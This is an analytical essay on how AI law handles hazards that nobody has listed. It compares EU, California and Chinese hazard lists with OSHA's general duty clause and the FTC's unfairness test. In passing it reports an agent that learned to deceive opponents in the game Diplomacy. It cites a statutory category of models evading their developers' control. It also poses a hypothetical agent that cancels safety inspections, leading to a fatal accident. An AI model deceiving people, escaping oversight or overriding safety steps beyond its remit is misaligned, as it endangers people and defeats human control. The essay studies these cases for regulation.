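# Regulating AI when the hazards cannot yet be enumerated

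## How hazard lists work in AI law, and what they leave out

Most AI law works from hazard lists. A hazard list is a closed set of uses, harms, capabilities or events that worry a legislature, which attaches duties to them. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants in the European Union will soon have to run a formal risk-management process because employment is on the EU's list. An unlisted hazard is a source of harm that no rule, test or reporting category in force names. A developer who finds one may have no duty to test for it or tell anyone.

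Older fields of safety law have the same gap. Factories, medicines and cars all go wrong in ways nobody listed beforehand, and their regulators have had decades to build tools for dealing with this. The gap is probably wider for AI, because one system can do thousands of jobs and its developers often learn what it can do only after they have built it. The size of the gap depends partly on what people mean by an unknown danger.

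### Risk, uncertainty and outcomes that nobody can list

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated two conditions that everyday speech runs together. Under risk, people know what could happen and how likely each outcome is. Under what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, they know what could happen but have no basis for the odds. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the most capable AI models add a harder case, in which analysts cannot even write down the outcomes. (Other writers call this radical uncertainty, deep uncertainty or unknown unknowns. Some just say "uncertainty" and leave the reader to work out which kind they mean.)

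A chatbot that sometimes defames people poses a risk that testers can measure. They can ask it two thousand questions, count the defamatory answers and report a rate. The rate in real use may differ, but nobody disputes what to count.

The risk that an AI model helps a small group make a biological weapon is a matter of Knightian uncertainty, because the outcome is easy to name but nobody has a defensible estimate of its likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 exercise by RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to the teams' plans. This is one result about the models of the time, and it doesn't show whether the same teams would do better later or find some other way to do mass harm with a model.

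The best available examples of outcomes that nobody could list in advance come from hindsight, because anyone who can describe an outcome now can also list it. Developers trained an AI agent to play the strategy game Diplomacy, and it unexpectedly learned to deceive and manipulate its human opponents. This was a novel failure mode, meaning one that neither the developers nor regulators had described beforehand. Testing AI models for deception has since become standard.

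The distinction affects whether anyone can estimate expected losses. Insurers often write the total loss up to time *t* as X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Z is the size of one loss. If events arrive at an average rate *r* and the average loss is *m*, the expected total is *r* × *m* × *t*. An insurer can estimate both *r* and *m* for a well-understood fault. For an AI-aided attack, an analyst can at least describe the loss and argue about *r*. For an event that nobody has described, an analyst has no losses to average or events to count, and so can't estimate either number.

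Drug regulators seldom face that problem. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it in a blood test and what it costs to treat. The open question is how often the drug causes it at a given dose. Carpenter and colleagues stress that medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that make harms countable. Some AI hazards may therefore be unlistable because similar institutions are missing, and may become listable as people build those institutions.

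Carpenter and colleagues propose adding hypothetical catastrophes to the list. One team writes detailed scenarios, a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the odds and the damage, and the two teams repeat the process. American terrorism insurance has already used a similar exercise. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. Their method does not address hazards the writers fail to imagine, and Carpenter and colleagues do not claim that it does.

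### Three lists and the duties they trigger

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists uses of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classed as "high-risk". The first applies when the AI is a product, or part of one, and other EU law already requires an outside body to check that product's safety. The second is Annex III, which lists use cases in eight areas. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education and vocational training, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

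The law classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If that use is on the list, the provider takes on the heavier duties described in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025). The provider must put the system through a conformity assessment, register it in an EU database and sign a declaration before selling it. Throughout the system's life, the provider must also look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they do only preparatory work, such as sorting documents, and do not materially influence a decision (ADVANT Nctm, *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*).

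Under these provisions, then, providers have a fairly open-ended duty to search for hazards only if their systems fall within Annex III, however strange the harms from other systems may be. A companion chatbot sold only for friendship is hard to place in any of the annex's eight areas. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems do not yet apply, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

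*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) lists outcomes. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which the statute identifies as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The statute also requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which it defines separately from catastrophic risk and which can sometimes involve only a single injury.

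Everything therefore hangs on what counts as a catastrophic risk, and the definition has several parts that must all hold:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The developer's model would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm comes from a single incident.
- In that incident the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

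The last of those behaviours is broad enough to cover methods of escape that nobody has thought of, but the rest of the definition excludes a lot. A model that contributed to one serious injury in each of ten thousand households would fall outside it, unless a court treated all the injuries as a single incident. The definition also covers only "foreseeable" risks. That normally includes risks a reasonable developer would have expected, even if the actual developer did not foresee them, but a truly novel failure mode would rarely qualify. From January 2027, SB 53 requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and developers it applies to, but as enacted, that review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

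China's list concerns content. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Its first appendix names 31 risks in five groups: eight kinds of content contrary to "socialist core values" (such as incitement to subvert the state, terrorism and pornography), nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failures of accuracy or reliability that matter in sensitive services such as medical information.

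Under the standard, providers test for those 31 risks with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which they refresh at least monthly. The bank has at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the rest. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard is a recommended one, according to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions, but it has more force than that suggests. Its introduction ties it to the filing and registration of AI services, and it builds on an earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (as copied by AGORA), which required providers to submit a safety assessment when they filed.

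Four of the 31 entries are catch-alls that nominally cover unlisted hazards. But someone has to write twenty test questions about a catch-all such as "other commercial violations", and the questions will cover only what that person thinks of. The list is also mostly about what a model writes or draws. An AI agent wrongly deleting a company's files would fit, if anywhere, under the catch-all for other people's "legitimate rights and interests", and a bank of questions is a poor way to find out whether an agent will do that.

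### Why general-purpose models strain lists

A list of uses makes sense when each product has a specific use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards date from the period of narrow systems and start from the system's intended purpose. A frontier model's purpose is hard to define because what the model can do depends on the user's prompt, the tools connected to it and the other software around it. Methods for predicting misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not systematically write out misuse scenarios.

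The legal scholar Noam Kolt calls the extreme cases "algorithmic black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for high-impact events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt gives several reasons to expect them from general-purpose models in particular. Developers find only the capabilities they test for, so others can go unnoticed. A flaw in a widely used model carries over into everything that other companies build on it. Models built for harmless purposes can also be quickly adapted for harmful ones. Researchers did this with machine-learning drug-discovery models and in six hours had designs for 40,000 chemical warfare agents. Finally, some damage falls on institutions rather than on any one person, as when easily produced false text erodes trust in public information, but product-safety law focuses on injuries to individual consumers.

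Kolt criticized a clause in the draft AI Act that excused the provider of a general-purpose system if its instructions ruled out high-risk uses. The finished Act has a separate chapter that regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research notes in *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. The chapter uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm specific to the most capable of these models, and a Code of Practice sets out how their makers should look for it. The European Commission's draft guidelines also propose treating a system as high-risk if its maker presents it as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude the listed uses, and an exclusion only in the terms of service would not be enough. The guidelines are non-binding, and the change would bring more systems under the high-risk rules without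 adding any hazard to the list.

The repair was also slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will begin on 2 December 2027, just over five years later.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) argues that a better list would not solve the problem. In Howell's view, risk management assumes that someone knows the possible outcomes, and with generative AI nobody does, so rules based on it cannot prevent the harms that matter here. Howell accepts that some harm is unavoidable in learning about the technology, and would keep rules specific to particular uses while focusing on redress and insurance for whatever goes wrong. The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy is weaker for extreme harms. Insurers cannot price a loss without some description of it, and that description is missing. Kolt also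 observes that no payment makes up for an irreversible catastrophe. Howell's position is much stronger for ordinary harms, where victims survive and can sue.

Risk regulation, as Kaminski describes it in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, measures and reduces a technology's harms on the assumption that people will use it anyway. It handles "known unknowns" better than surprises, and it tends to overlook harms that are hard to measure, sometimes to an absurd degree. Kaminski cites a complaint that the American nuclear regulator declined to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk. Risk regulation also usually gives injured people no way to claim compensation. This concerns Kaminski partly for reasons of fairness and partly because authorities can learn from lawsuits about harms that their categories missed.

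### What lists are good for

Lists are still useful because they give companies what lawyers call fair notice. By reading Annex III, even a small company without much legal help can find out whether the heavy duties will apply before it builds anything. This notice matters most where breaking the law carries penalties. Fry notes that legal certainty for investors is among the AI Act's official aims. SB 53 also addresses certainty explicitly, requiring officials who review its definitions to consider whether a developer could tell in advance that the law applied to it, how simple that judgment is, and whether outsiders could check it.

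Enforcement is easier as well. An inspector can sample a chatbot's answers and compare the result with the 90 percent threshold. Arguing over whether the system was reasonably safe takes much longer, and a regulator with few staff may never start. Fry traces the wider trend of sorting activities by risk to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers wanted to assign scarce inspectors to the worst dangers and stop burdening everyone else.

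Lists also limit officials, because a regulator who may act only against named uses cannot easily punish an unpopular company for something nobody had forbidden. China's catch-all entries show the trade-off. "Other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations" covers more than a named offence but gives a company much less guidance on how to comply.

Legislators can also add to a list. The EU has just added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Act also provides for a yearly review of Annex III, after which the Commission can add uses itself, subject to conditions. Kolt considered this procedure cumbersome and brittle when it was still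 a draft. But even a quick procedure starts only after someone has identified the hazard.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Waiting for that moment has a drawback, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described as a dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to control, but nobody can predict its social effects. By the time those effects are plain, the technology is part of the economy and control has become slow and expensive. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, in a passage that Kolt quotes. Hazard lists are prone to this problem because their entries are usually added late, after experience has revealed the hazard.

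The precautionary principle is the best-known answer. It has no agreed definition, according to Kaminski, but the core idea is that officials should try to prevent serious harm without waiting for scientific proof of cause and effect. Mild versions permit early action, while strict versions require regulation until someone shows that there is no serious danger. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, takes a precautionary approach, arguing that policymakers should address AI's future risks now even though nobody can quantify them. Critics reply that precaution can itself do harm, since banning a useful technology also hurts people, and many of them want officials to weigh measured harms against measured benefits.

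The precautionary principle is also hard to apply to unlisted hazards. An EU court has described it as requiring measures against "specific potential risks", which means someone must identify a risk before the principle applies. Read this way, the principle helps with Knightian uncertainty, where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, and does little about outcomes nobody can list. It covers those only as a default ban, which keeps a whole class of products off the market until their makers produce evidence of safety. The United States does this for medicines and nuclear reactors, despite its reputation for hostility to precaution.

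### The tools, and five questions to put to them

Kolt recommends using a portfolio of measures that are unlikely to fail together, rather than relying on any one approach. The available tools differ a good deal in when they take effect and who carries them out.

A general duty is a legal duty to keep people safe, or to avoid unfair harm, that does not name the hazards it covers. It can apply to a new danger as soon as it appears, but a company may not know what the duty requires until an official or a judge decides.

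Under licensing, or approval before release, nobody may sell or use a product until an authority has accepted evidence about it, so the burden of proof is on the maker. Kaminski surveyed AI laws and bills while the EU's AI Act was still a draft and found no true licensing scheme among them.

Post-market surveillance is the organised collection and analysis of data on how a product behaves once people are using it. It is meant to catch problems that testing missed, and it often comes with a power to order a recall.

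Incident reporting is a duty or an invitation to tell an authority about certain harmful or dangerous events. A legal definition, called the reporting trigger, determines which events count. It may also cover near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Institute for Law & AI argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the EU duty on makers of frontier models depends on the meaning of "serious incident".

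Liability lets injured people sue for compensation. Judges need no list of hazards, because they apply general ideas such as negligence to whatever happened. But the injured person has to prove what caused the harm, and Kaminski doubts that this works well where harms are small, cumulative or not physical.

Management-based regulation requires a firm to find, assess and control its own risks and to document how it does so. The people looking for risks are those who know the system best, but they also have the most to lose from finding any.

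Technical search uses experiments, before or after release, to look for failures that nobody specified. It is a laboratory method with no legal force, but several of the legal tools depend heavily on developers and researchers being able to look for such failures.

The same five questions apply to all of these, whether the hazard is a factory machine or a chatbot:

1. **Does the wording reach an unlisted hazard?** If the law does not cover the event, speed and good intentions make no difference.
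2. **Who detects the hazard, and how fast?** It may be the developer, a user, a doctor or a journalist. The Collingridge dilemma makes the time count, since each month of wider use makes correction harder.
3. **Does the news reach someone with the power to act?** A company's engineers can know about a fault for a long while before any regulator does, and a regulator may hold reports that nobody reads.
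4. **What action follows?** The answer can be anything from a recall to a polite letter. A tool that detects a hazard and changes nothing has only produced a record.
5. **What does the tool cost in delay and false alarms?** An approval scheme can keep a safe and useful product from people who need it. A broad reporting duty can bury the one report that matters under thousands that do not, and the officials who drafted the narrow triggers in current AI law had some reason to fear that.

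## The general duty clause in American workplace safety law

Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, known as the general duty clause, requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring their workers, or are likely to. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, enforces the clause alongside detailed standards for particular dangers such as asbestos and fixed ladders. A House committee said in 1970 that the clause would protect people working in "unique circumstances that no standard has yet been enacted to cover".

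It has covered some odd things. Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause* gives three examples of hazards without a federal standard: combustible dust, diacetyl (a butter flavouring that can scar the lungs) and gas blows, in which workers clean out a pipe by forcing gas through it. As OSHA (2003) explained in a letter to an employer, the agency uses the clause only where no standard applies, and it must prove four things:

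1. Employees faced a hazard that the employer had not removed from the workplace.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was killing or seriously injuring people, or probably would.
4. A feasible method existed to remove the hazard or greatly reduce it.

This test grew out of rulings by the courts and by the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal that hears employers' challenges. Which new dangers the clause can cover depends most on the second element.

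### SeaWorld and the killer whale

On 24 February 2010 a killer whale named Tilikum killed Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, Florida. During a show, Brancheau was lying on a platform a few inches under water, and Tilikum was supposed to copy her by rolling over. Instead, the whale pulled her into the pool. OSHA had no standard for working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the citation by two votes to one in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014).

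The first and third elements needed little argument because close contact with a killer whale had just killed someone. SeaWorld contested only the recognition of the hazard and the remedy.

Most of the evidence that SeaWorld recognized the hazard came from the company itself. SeaWorld let nobody swim with Tilikum, a whale that had killed a trainer at a Canadian park in 1991, and made visitors keep their distance even on dry land. Its incident reports described other whales biting trainers, lunging at them and pulling them into the water. In 2006 one whale repeatedly dragged a trainer underwater for about ten minutes. Managers had circulated comments among the company's parks urging caution with killer whales in general.

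SeaWorld replied that it controlled the danger by rewarding its whales for good behaviour and teaching trainers to spot "precursors", signs that a whale may be about to turn aggressive. But by SeaWorld's own reports, whales in several incidents had given no such warning or had not responded to emergency procedures. The administrative law judge who first heard the case also objected to making trainers responsible for predicting an unpredictable animal's behaviour, because the Act puts the duty on the employer.

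Using safety records this way puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because a company that logs its near misses gives OSHA proof that it recognized the hazard, while one that logs nothing is harder to cite. Recognition by the rest of the industry also counts, so a company gains less by not keeping logs, but only if other firms keep better records.

OSHA proposed physical barriers or a minimum distance between trainers and whales as a remedy. A remedy is feasible if it is economically and technologically possible. This was easy to show because, after the death, SeaWorld had imposed distance or barriers for all work with Tilikum and had stopped trainers from swimming with any of its whales. SeaWorld also never argued that such limits would hurt its profits.

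OSHA must also show that an employer's existing precautions are inadequate, and it sometimes fails to do so. It once wanted the Postal Service to give letter carriers different reflective clothing, but could not show that poor visibility had caused accidents involving carriers wearing the clothing they already had.

The fine was only $7,000. OSHA had proposed $70,000 for a wilful violation, but the judge found the violation serious rather than wilful, noting that no specific standard covered work with killer whales.

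### The dissent, and a proposal to adopt it

Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He relied mainly on a 1986 case in which the Review Commission threw out a citation against Pelron, a chemical manufacturer, after an explosion. The Commission had reasoned that some industrial work is dangerous by nature and that an employer can never remove the risks inherent in its business. Kavanaugh argued that close contact with whales was part of SeaWorld's show, as tackling is part of football. The Labor Department had said it would not regulate tackling or the speed of racing cars, and he saw no rational way to distinguish those from the whale shows. He also argued that Congress could not have meant, in 1970, to let the department redesign sports and entertainment.

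The majority answered that the Pelron ruling protects employers only from citations for hazards they cannot prevent. SeaWorld could prevent this hazard and stay open, as its own changes had shown. The majority was less convincing on football. It mostly said that SeaWorld had not raised the comparison before the Commission, which is a procedural answer to a fair question about how far the clause extends.

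Eleven years later OSHA came to agree with the dissent. OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), a rule proposed on 1 July, would exempt a hazard from the clause if three conditions hold. The risky activity must be integral to a professional or performance-based occupation, the hazard must be impossible to eliminate without fundamentally altering the activity, and the employer must have made reasonable efforts to control the hazard. The proposal's open-ended list of sectors includes animal performance, motorsports, combat simulation and dangerous kinds of journalism. OSHA estimated that the change would affect only about 1,500 employees at 514 employers.

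That estimate may be too low. The law firm Jenner & Block's *OSHA’s Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape* points out that the reasoning applies to any work with inherent risks. The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* (2025) says the proposal aims to reverse the SeaWorld result and write the dissent into the rules. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA’s “Interpretation of the General Duty Clause” proposed rule* and the consumer group Public Citizen's *Comments to OSHA on Proposed Interpretation of General Duty Clause* both opposed the proposal.

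The proposal was still not final in August 2026. *Nothing Is Final Yet* (2026), a post by the safety-training company NASP, and J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) both predicted that public hearings that month would cover it. But OSHA's detailed timetable for 19 to 26 August (OSHA, 2026) had no session on it, and the agency's hearing procedures (OSHA, 2026) did not list the proposal's docket number.

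To support its argument, OSHA cited the major questions doctrine, under which American courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides something of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in 2022 to block OSHA's rule that large employers require Covid vaccination or testing. An official who used a broadly worded duty to stop the release of a major AI model would probably face the same objection, so a legislature that wanted the duty to go that far would be wise to say so in the statute.

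### Amazon's warehouses

The Amazon cases are the closest the clause has come to addressing harm from work paced by software. Amazon uses software to assign warehouse tasks and track how quickly people do them. OSHA opened inspections at three sites on 18 July 2022 and at three more on 1 August, after a referral from federal prosecutors in New York. It cited Amazon for violations at the first three in January 2023, according to the US Department of Labor's *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers*.

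The citations concerned ergonomics, the fit between a job and the human body. Inspectors found that workers faced a high risk of back and other musculoskeletal injuries because they frequently lifted heavy packages, twisted and made long reaches, and worked long hours. The agency's head described the work as "designed for speed but not safety". Inspectors did not need to explain how any algorithm worked, because they could watch people lifting and read the injury logs that Amazon had to keep.

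OSHA issued an ergonomics standard in November 2000, but Congress repealed it four months later for political reasons. That left OSHA with no specific standard to enforce, but the general duty clause still covered ergonomic hazards.

The proposed fines for the first three warehouses came to $60,269, a negligible sum for a company of Amazon's size. They included one for exposing workers to the risk of being struck by objects. The December 2024 settlement was more substantial, covering several hundred thousand workers and replacing ten trials due to begin in early 2025. The US Department of Labor announced that Amazon had agreed to pay $145,000, assess ergonomic risks across its sites at least yearly, test engineering controls, give workers anonymous ways to raise concerns, and meet OSHA twice a year to review injury data. OSHA could inspect the cited sites to monitor progress.

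The announcement also listed measures Amazon had already taken at various sites, such as adjustable workstations, new conveyors and job rotation. The announced terms set no maximum work rate. Amazon itself would look for risks and choose controls, so in practice the general duty led to management-based regulation. The agreement was to last two years, until December 2026, and either side could seek to end it after one.

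Because the case ended in a settlement, no judge decided whether the pace of work was a recognised hazard or whether slowing it was feasible. Detection also depended heavily on Amazon's records. OSHA had cited the company for 14 recordkeeping violations in December 2022, and when the case settled, prosecutors were still investigating whether the company had fraudulently hidden its true injury rates.

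### How often OSHA uses the clause, and how fast it works

Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* reports that the clause accounts for a very small share of OSHA's citations each year, partly because of the four-part test. A breach of a specific standard is easier to prove, because inspectors don't have to show that the industry recognises the danger.

It is harder to say how often the citations survive a challenge. The cases here include one that the government won on appeal (SeaWorld), two that it lost (Pelron and the Postal Service) and one that it settled before trial (Amazon). Contested cases are also unrepresentative, since employers have little reason to fight a small fine when they expect to lose.

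The delays are clearer. SeaWorld's appeal ended four years after Brancheau's death, and Amazon's settlement came 29 months after the first inspections. But both counts start late. Tilikum had been involved in another trainer's death 19 years before Brancheau's. California safety inspectors also investigated the 2006 attack at SeaWorld's San Diego park. They issued no citation, but wrote in February 2007 that short of ending all water work with the whales, there was "no guarantee" of keeping employees safe. A regulator therefore had the essential information three years before Brancheau died, although the attack that killed her, in Orlando, began on a shallow platform rather than in deep water.

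Still, using the clause can be quicker than writing a standard. OSHA has been using it against dangerous heat, as NASP notes, while its heat standard is not due until October 2027. Increased use of the clause may also prompt the agency to write specific standards, according to Safety+Health.

### Fair notice

Employers can reasonably complain that they can't tell in advance what a duty this vague requires. SeaWorld argued on constitutional grounds that it had no fair notice that the law would require barriers and distance.

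Courts have met the objection by narrowing the clause. They count only preventable hazards as "recognised", or they apply the clause only where a prudent employer in the same industry would have known that the law required OSHA's remedy. SeaWorld lost on this reading because it had used similar measures after earlier incidents and could have expected OSHA to require them. It also pointed to a 2007 decision in California not to cite it, but a state agency had made that decision about a different park and had attached a warning.

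This answer works for a company in SeaWorld's position, but it is less useful to a small firm with no incident history and no lawyer. Business groups have made the broader argument for years. *OSHA Hearing* (Barab, 2018), a blog post by former OSHA official Jordan Barab, reports that the US Chamber of Commerce's witness at a congressional hearing accused OSHA of using the clause as a substitute for making rules. Barab countered that the Chamber did not want OSHA to make rules either. But in later testimony he conceded that relying on the clause alone makes it harder for employers to work out what they have to do.

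It is fair to employers to require proof that a prudent employer would already have known about the danger and the remedy, but the more firmly courts insist on this, the less the clause can do about new hazards. The clause works well for known hazards that no standard lists, but hardly at all for unknown ones. Diacetyl, a butter flavouring, is an example. In 2000 a doctor reported a cluster of severe lung disease among former workers at a popcorn factory in Missouri. Before that, few employers had any reason to suspect the flavouring, and OSHA would have struggled to prove that the hazard was recognized. Once investigators had traced the disease to the flavouring, the clause could apply without a new standard, but this came too late to protect the workers who had already fallen ill.

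### Britain's broader duty

Britain's general duty omits the word "recognised". In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens reported that Britain had too much safety law, scattered across too many statutes, and that people had come to see safety as the inspectors' job. The Act that followed, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Other sections impose similar duties on employers towards members of the public whom the work endangers, and on firms that design or supply equipment for use at work.

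The test for "reasonably practicable" goes back to a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Act also requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas OSHA has to prove that a feasible remedy existed. A British employer therefore has more reason to look for hazards. But a British court is unlikely to convict an employer over a risk that no reasonable person would have appreciated.

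According to official figures, accidents at work in Great Britain killed 651 employees in 1974 and 124 workers in the year to March 2025, with the self-employed included only in the later count. The Act does not account for all of the fall. Coal mining and much of heavy industry disappeared over the same decades, and far more people now work in offices and shops. Deaths were also falling before 1974, and machinery and emergency medicine have improved since. Estimating the Act's effect would require at least comparing the same jobs over time, and even that would not separate the effect of the general duty from that of the many detailed regulations that Parliament and ministers added later.

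### The four elements and a novel AI failure

Suppose a chemical company lets an AI agent schedule its maintenance, and the agent starts cancelling safety inspections because they slow production. Nobody had described this failure beforehand. A valve that an inspector would have replaced then bursts and kills a worker.

After the death, OSHA could easily prove that a hazard existed and was deadly. To act earlier, it would have had to learn about the cancellations and then show that they were likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

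Recognition would depend largely on how OSHA described the hazard. No one had recognised the hazard of an AI agent cancelling inspections to raise output, but every chemical company has recognised for decades the hazard of nobody checking whether safety inspections take place. In the SeaWorld case OSHA described the hazard broadly, as close contact with killer whales, and did not have to show that anyone had foreseen a whale seizing a trainer from that platform. A broad description brings more novel failures under the clause, but it weakens the answer to the fair-notice objection, because a company may know that a danger exists in general and not know what to do about it. Published reports of similar failures would gradually resolve the question of recognition, since each makes it harder for the next company to claim it did not know of the hazard.

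A remedy may be easier to find than it seems, even though nobody knows how to make an AI agent perfectly predictable. Nobody knew how to make Tilikum predictable either, and a barrier still worked. The equivalent here would be to require a person's approval before the agent cancels an inspection. The company might answer, as Kavanaugh might have, that the whole point of an agent is to act without approval. That argument would be weak for one scheduling task and stronger for a product sold mainly on its ability to work alone.

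Even a successful citation would be against the chemical company, because the clause binds employers and protects only their employees. The agent's developer would have no duty under it unless its own staff were in danger. A customer or neighbour hurt by the same failure would have to rely on other law, such as product liability or the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair practices. The clause also covers only death and serious physical harm, so OSHA could not have cited the company if the agent had wiped its accounts instead of cancelling its inspections.

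## The Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair practices, applied to AI

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Like OSHA's clause, it is a general duty that lists no specific hazards, but it protects consumers rather than employees and covers lost money as well as physical injury. Congress chose the wording in 1938, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since applied it to data breaches, mobile apps and facial recognition without needing a new statute for each.

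### The tests for unfairness and deception

The Act's test for unfairness, quoted in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, has three parts. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, "substantial injury to consumers". Consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury. The benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh it.

A small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial. A practice that causes one injury in each of ten thousand households could therefore be unfair under section 5, though it would probably fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. The words "likely to cause" also allow the FTC, in theory, to act before anyone is hurt. The test is broader than OSHA's clause because it does not require that the company or its industry had recognised the hazard.

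Deception is a separate test from unfairness, and it doesn't require the FTC to prove injury. The FTC asks whether a company said or omitted something that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about a matter affecting their choices. If a developer advertises that its AI agent cannot act outside the folder a user gives it, and the agent can, the FTC can bring a case over the advertisement without explaining why the agent misbehaved. For many novel failures, a deception case is therefore easier to bring, but only against companies that have made promises.

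The unfairness test is narrower than it once was. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children. The Washington Post's editorial board said this would make the agency a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. The FTC set out the test's three parts in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress wrote them into the Act in 1994.

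### Rite Aid's facial recognition

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of its shops. It didn't tell customers, and it told employees not to. No federal law listed facial recognition in shops as a hazard.

The FTC (2023) described in its complaint how the system worked. Rite Aid and its contractors built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people from security camera stills, employees' phone photographs and occasionally pictures from the news. The company trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Cameras then photographed everyone who came in, and software scored how closely each face resembled those on the list. If a score passed a threshold, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most entries, the instruction was to approach the person,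 ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

Rite Aid rarely recorded whether an alert was correct, and the FTC could not give an overall error rate, relying instead on implausible matches. In one five-day period, a single watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 2,000 alerts would have required one person to be in two distant places within a short time. Employees also called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture they themselves described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

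The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take five kinds of reasonable precaution:

- **Assessing the risks, including whether some groups would suffer more.** An internal presentation had named only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". About 80 percent of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the shops with facial recognition were in other areas.
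- **Checking accuracy before use.** The first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for false identifications, and Rite Aid did not ask whether anyone had tested the product.
- **Keeping poor photographs off the watchlist.**
- **Training and supervising the employees who acted on alerts.**
- **Tracking false matches once the system was running.**

Apart from the rule about photographs, a company could apply all of these precautions to almost any AI system, but they guard against a foreseeable failure. In its complaint, the FTC called the risks "reasonably foreseeable" and noted that many facial recognition products make more errors with Black and Asian faces. Rite Aid therefore shows that section 5 can cover an unlisted hazard, but it provides little evidence about whether section 5 covers a failure that a careful company would also have missed.

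Rite Aid settled, and no court tested the allegations. Levy's *Rite Aid reaches settlement with FTC over use of facial recognition* reproduces a statement in which the company said it respected the FTC's inquiry but "fundamentally" disagreed. The settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, according to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023). Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them. If it used another biometric security system, it would have to tell the people it enrolled, investigate complaints, and stop if it could not control the risks.

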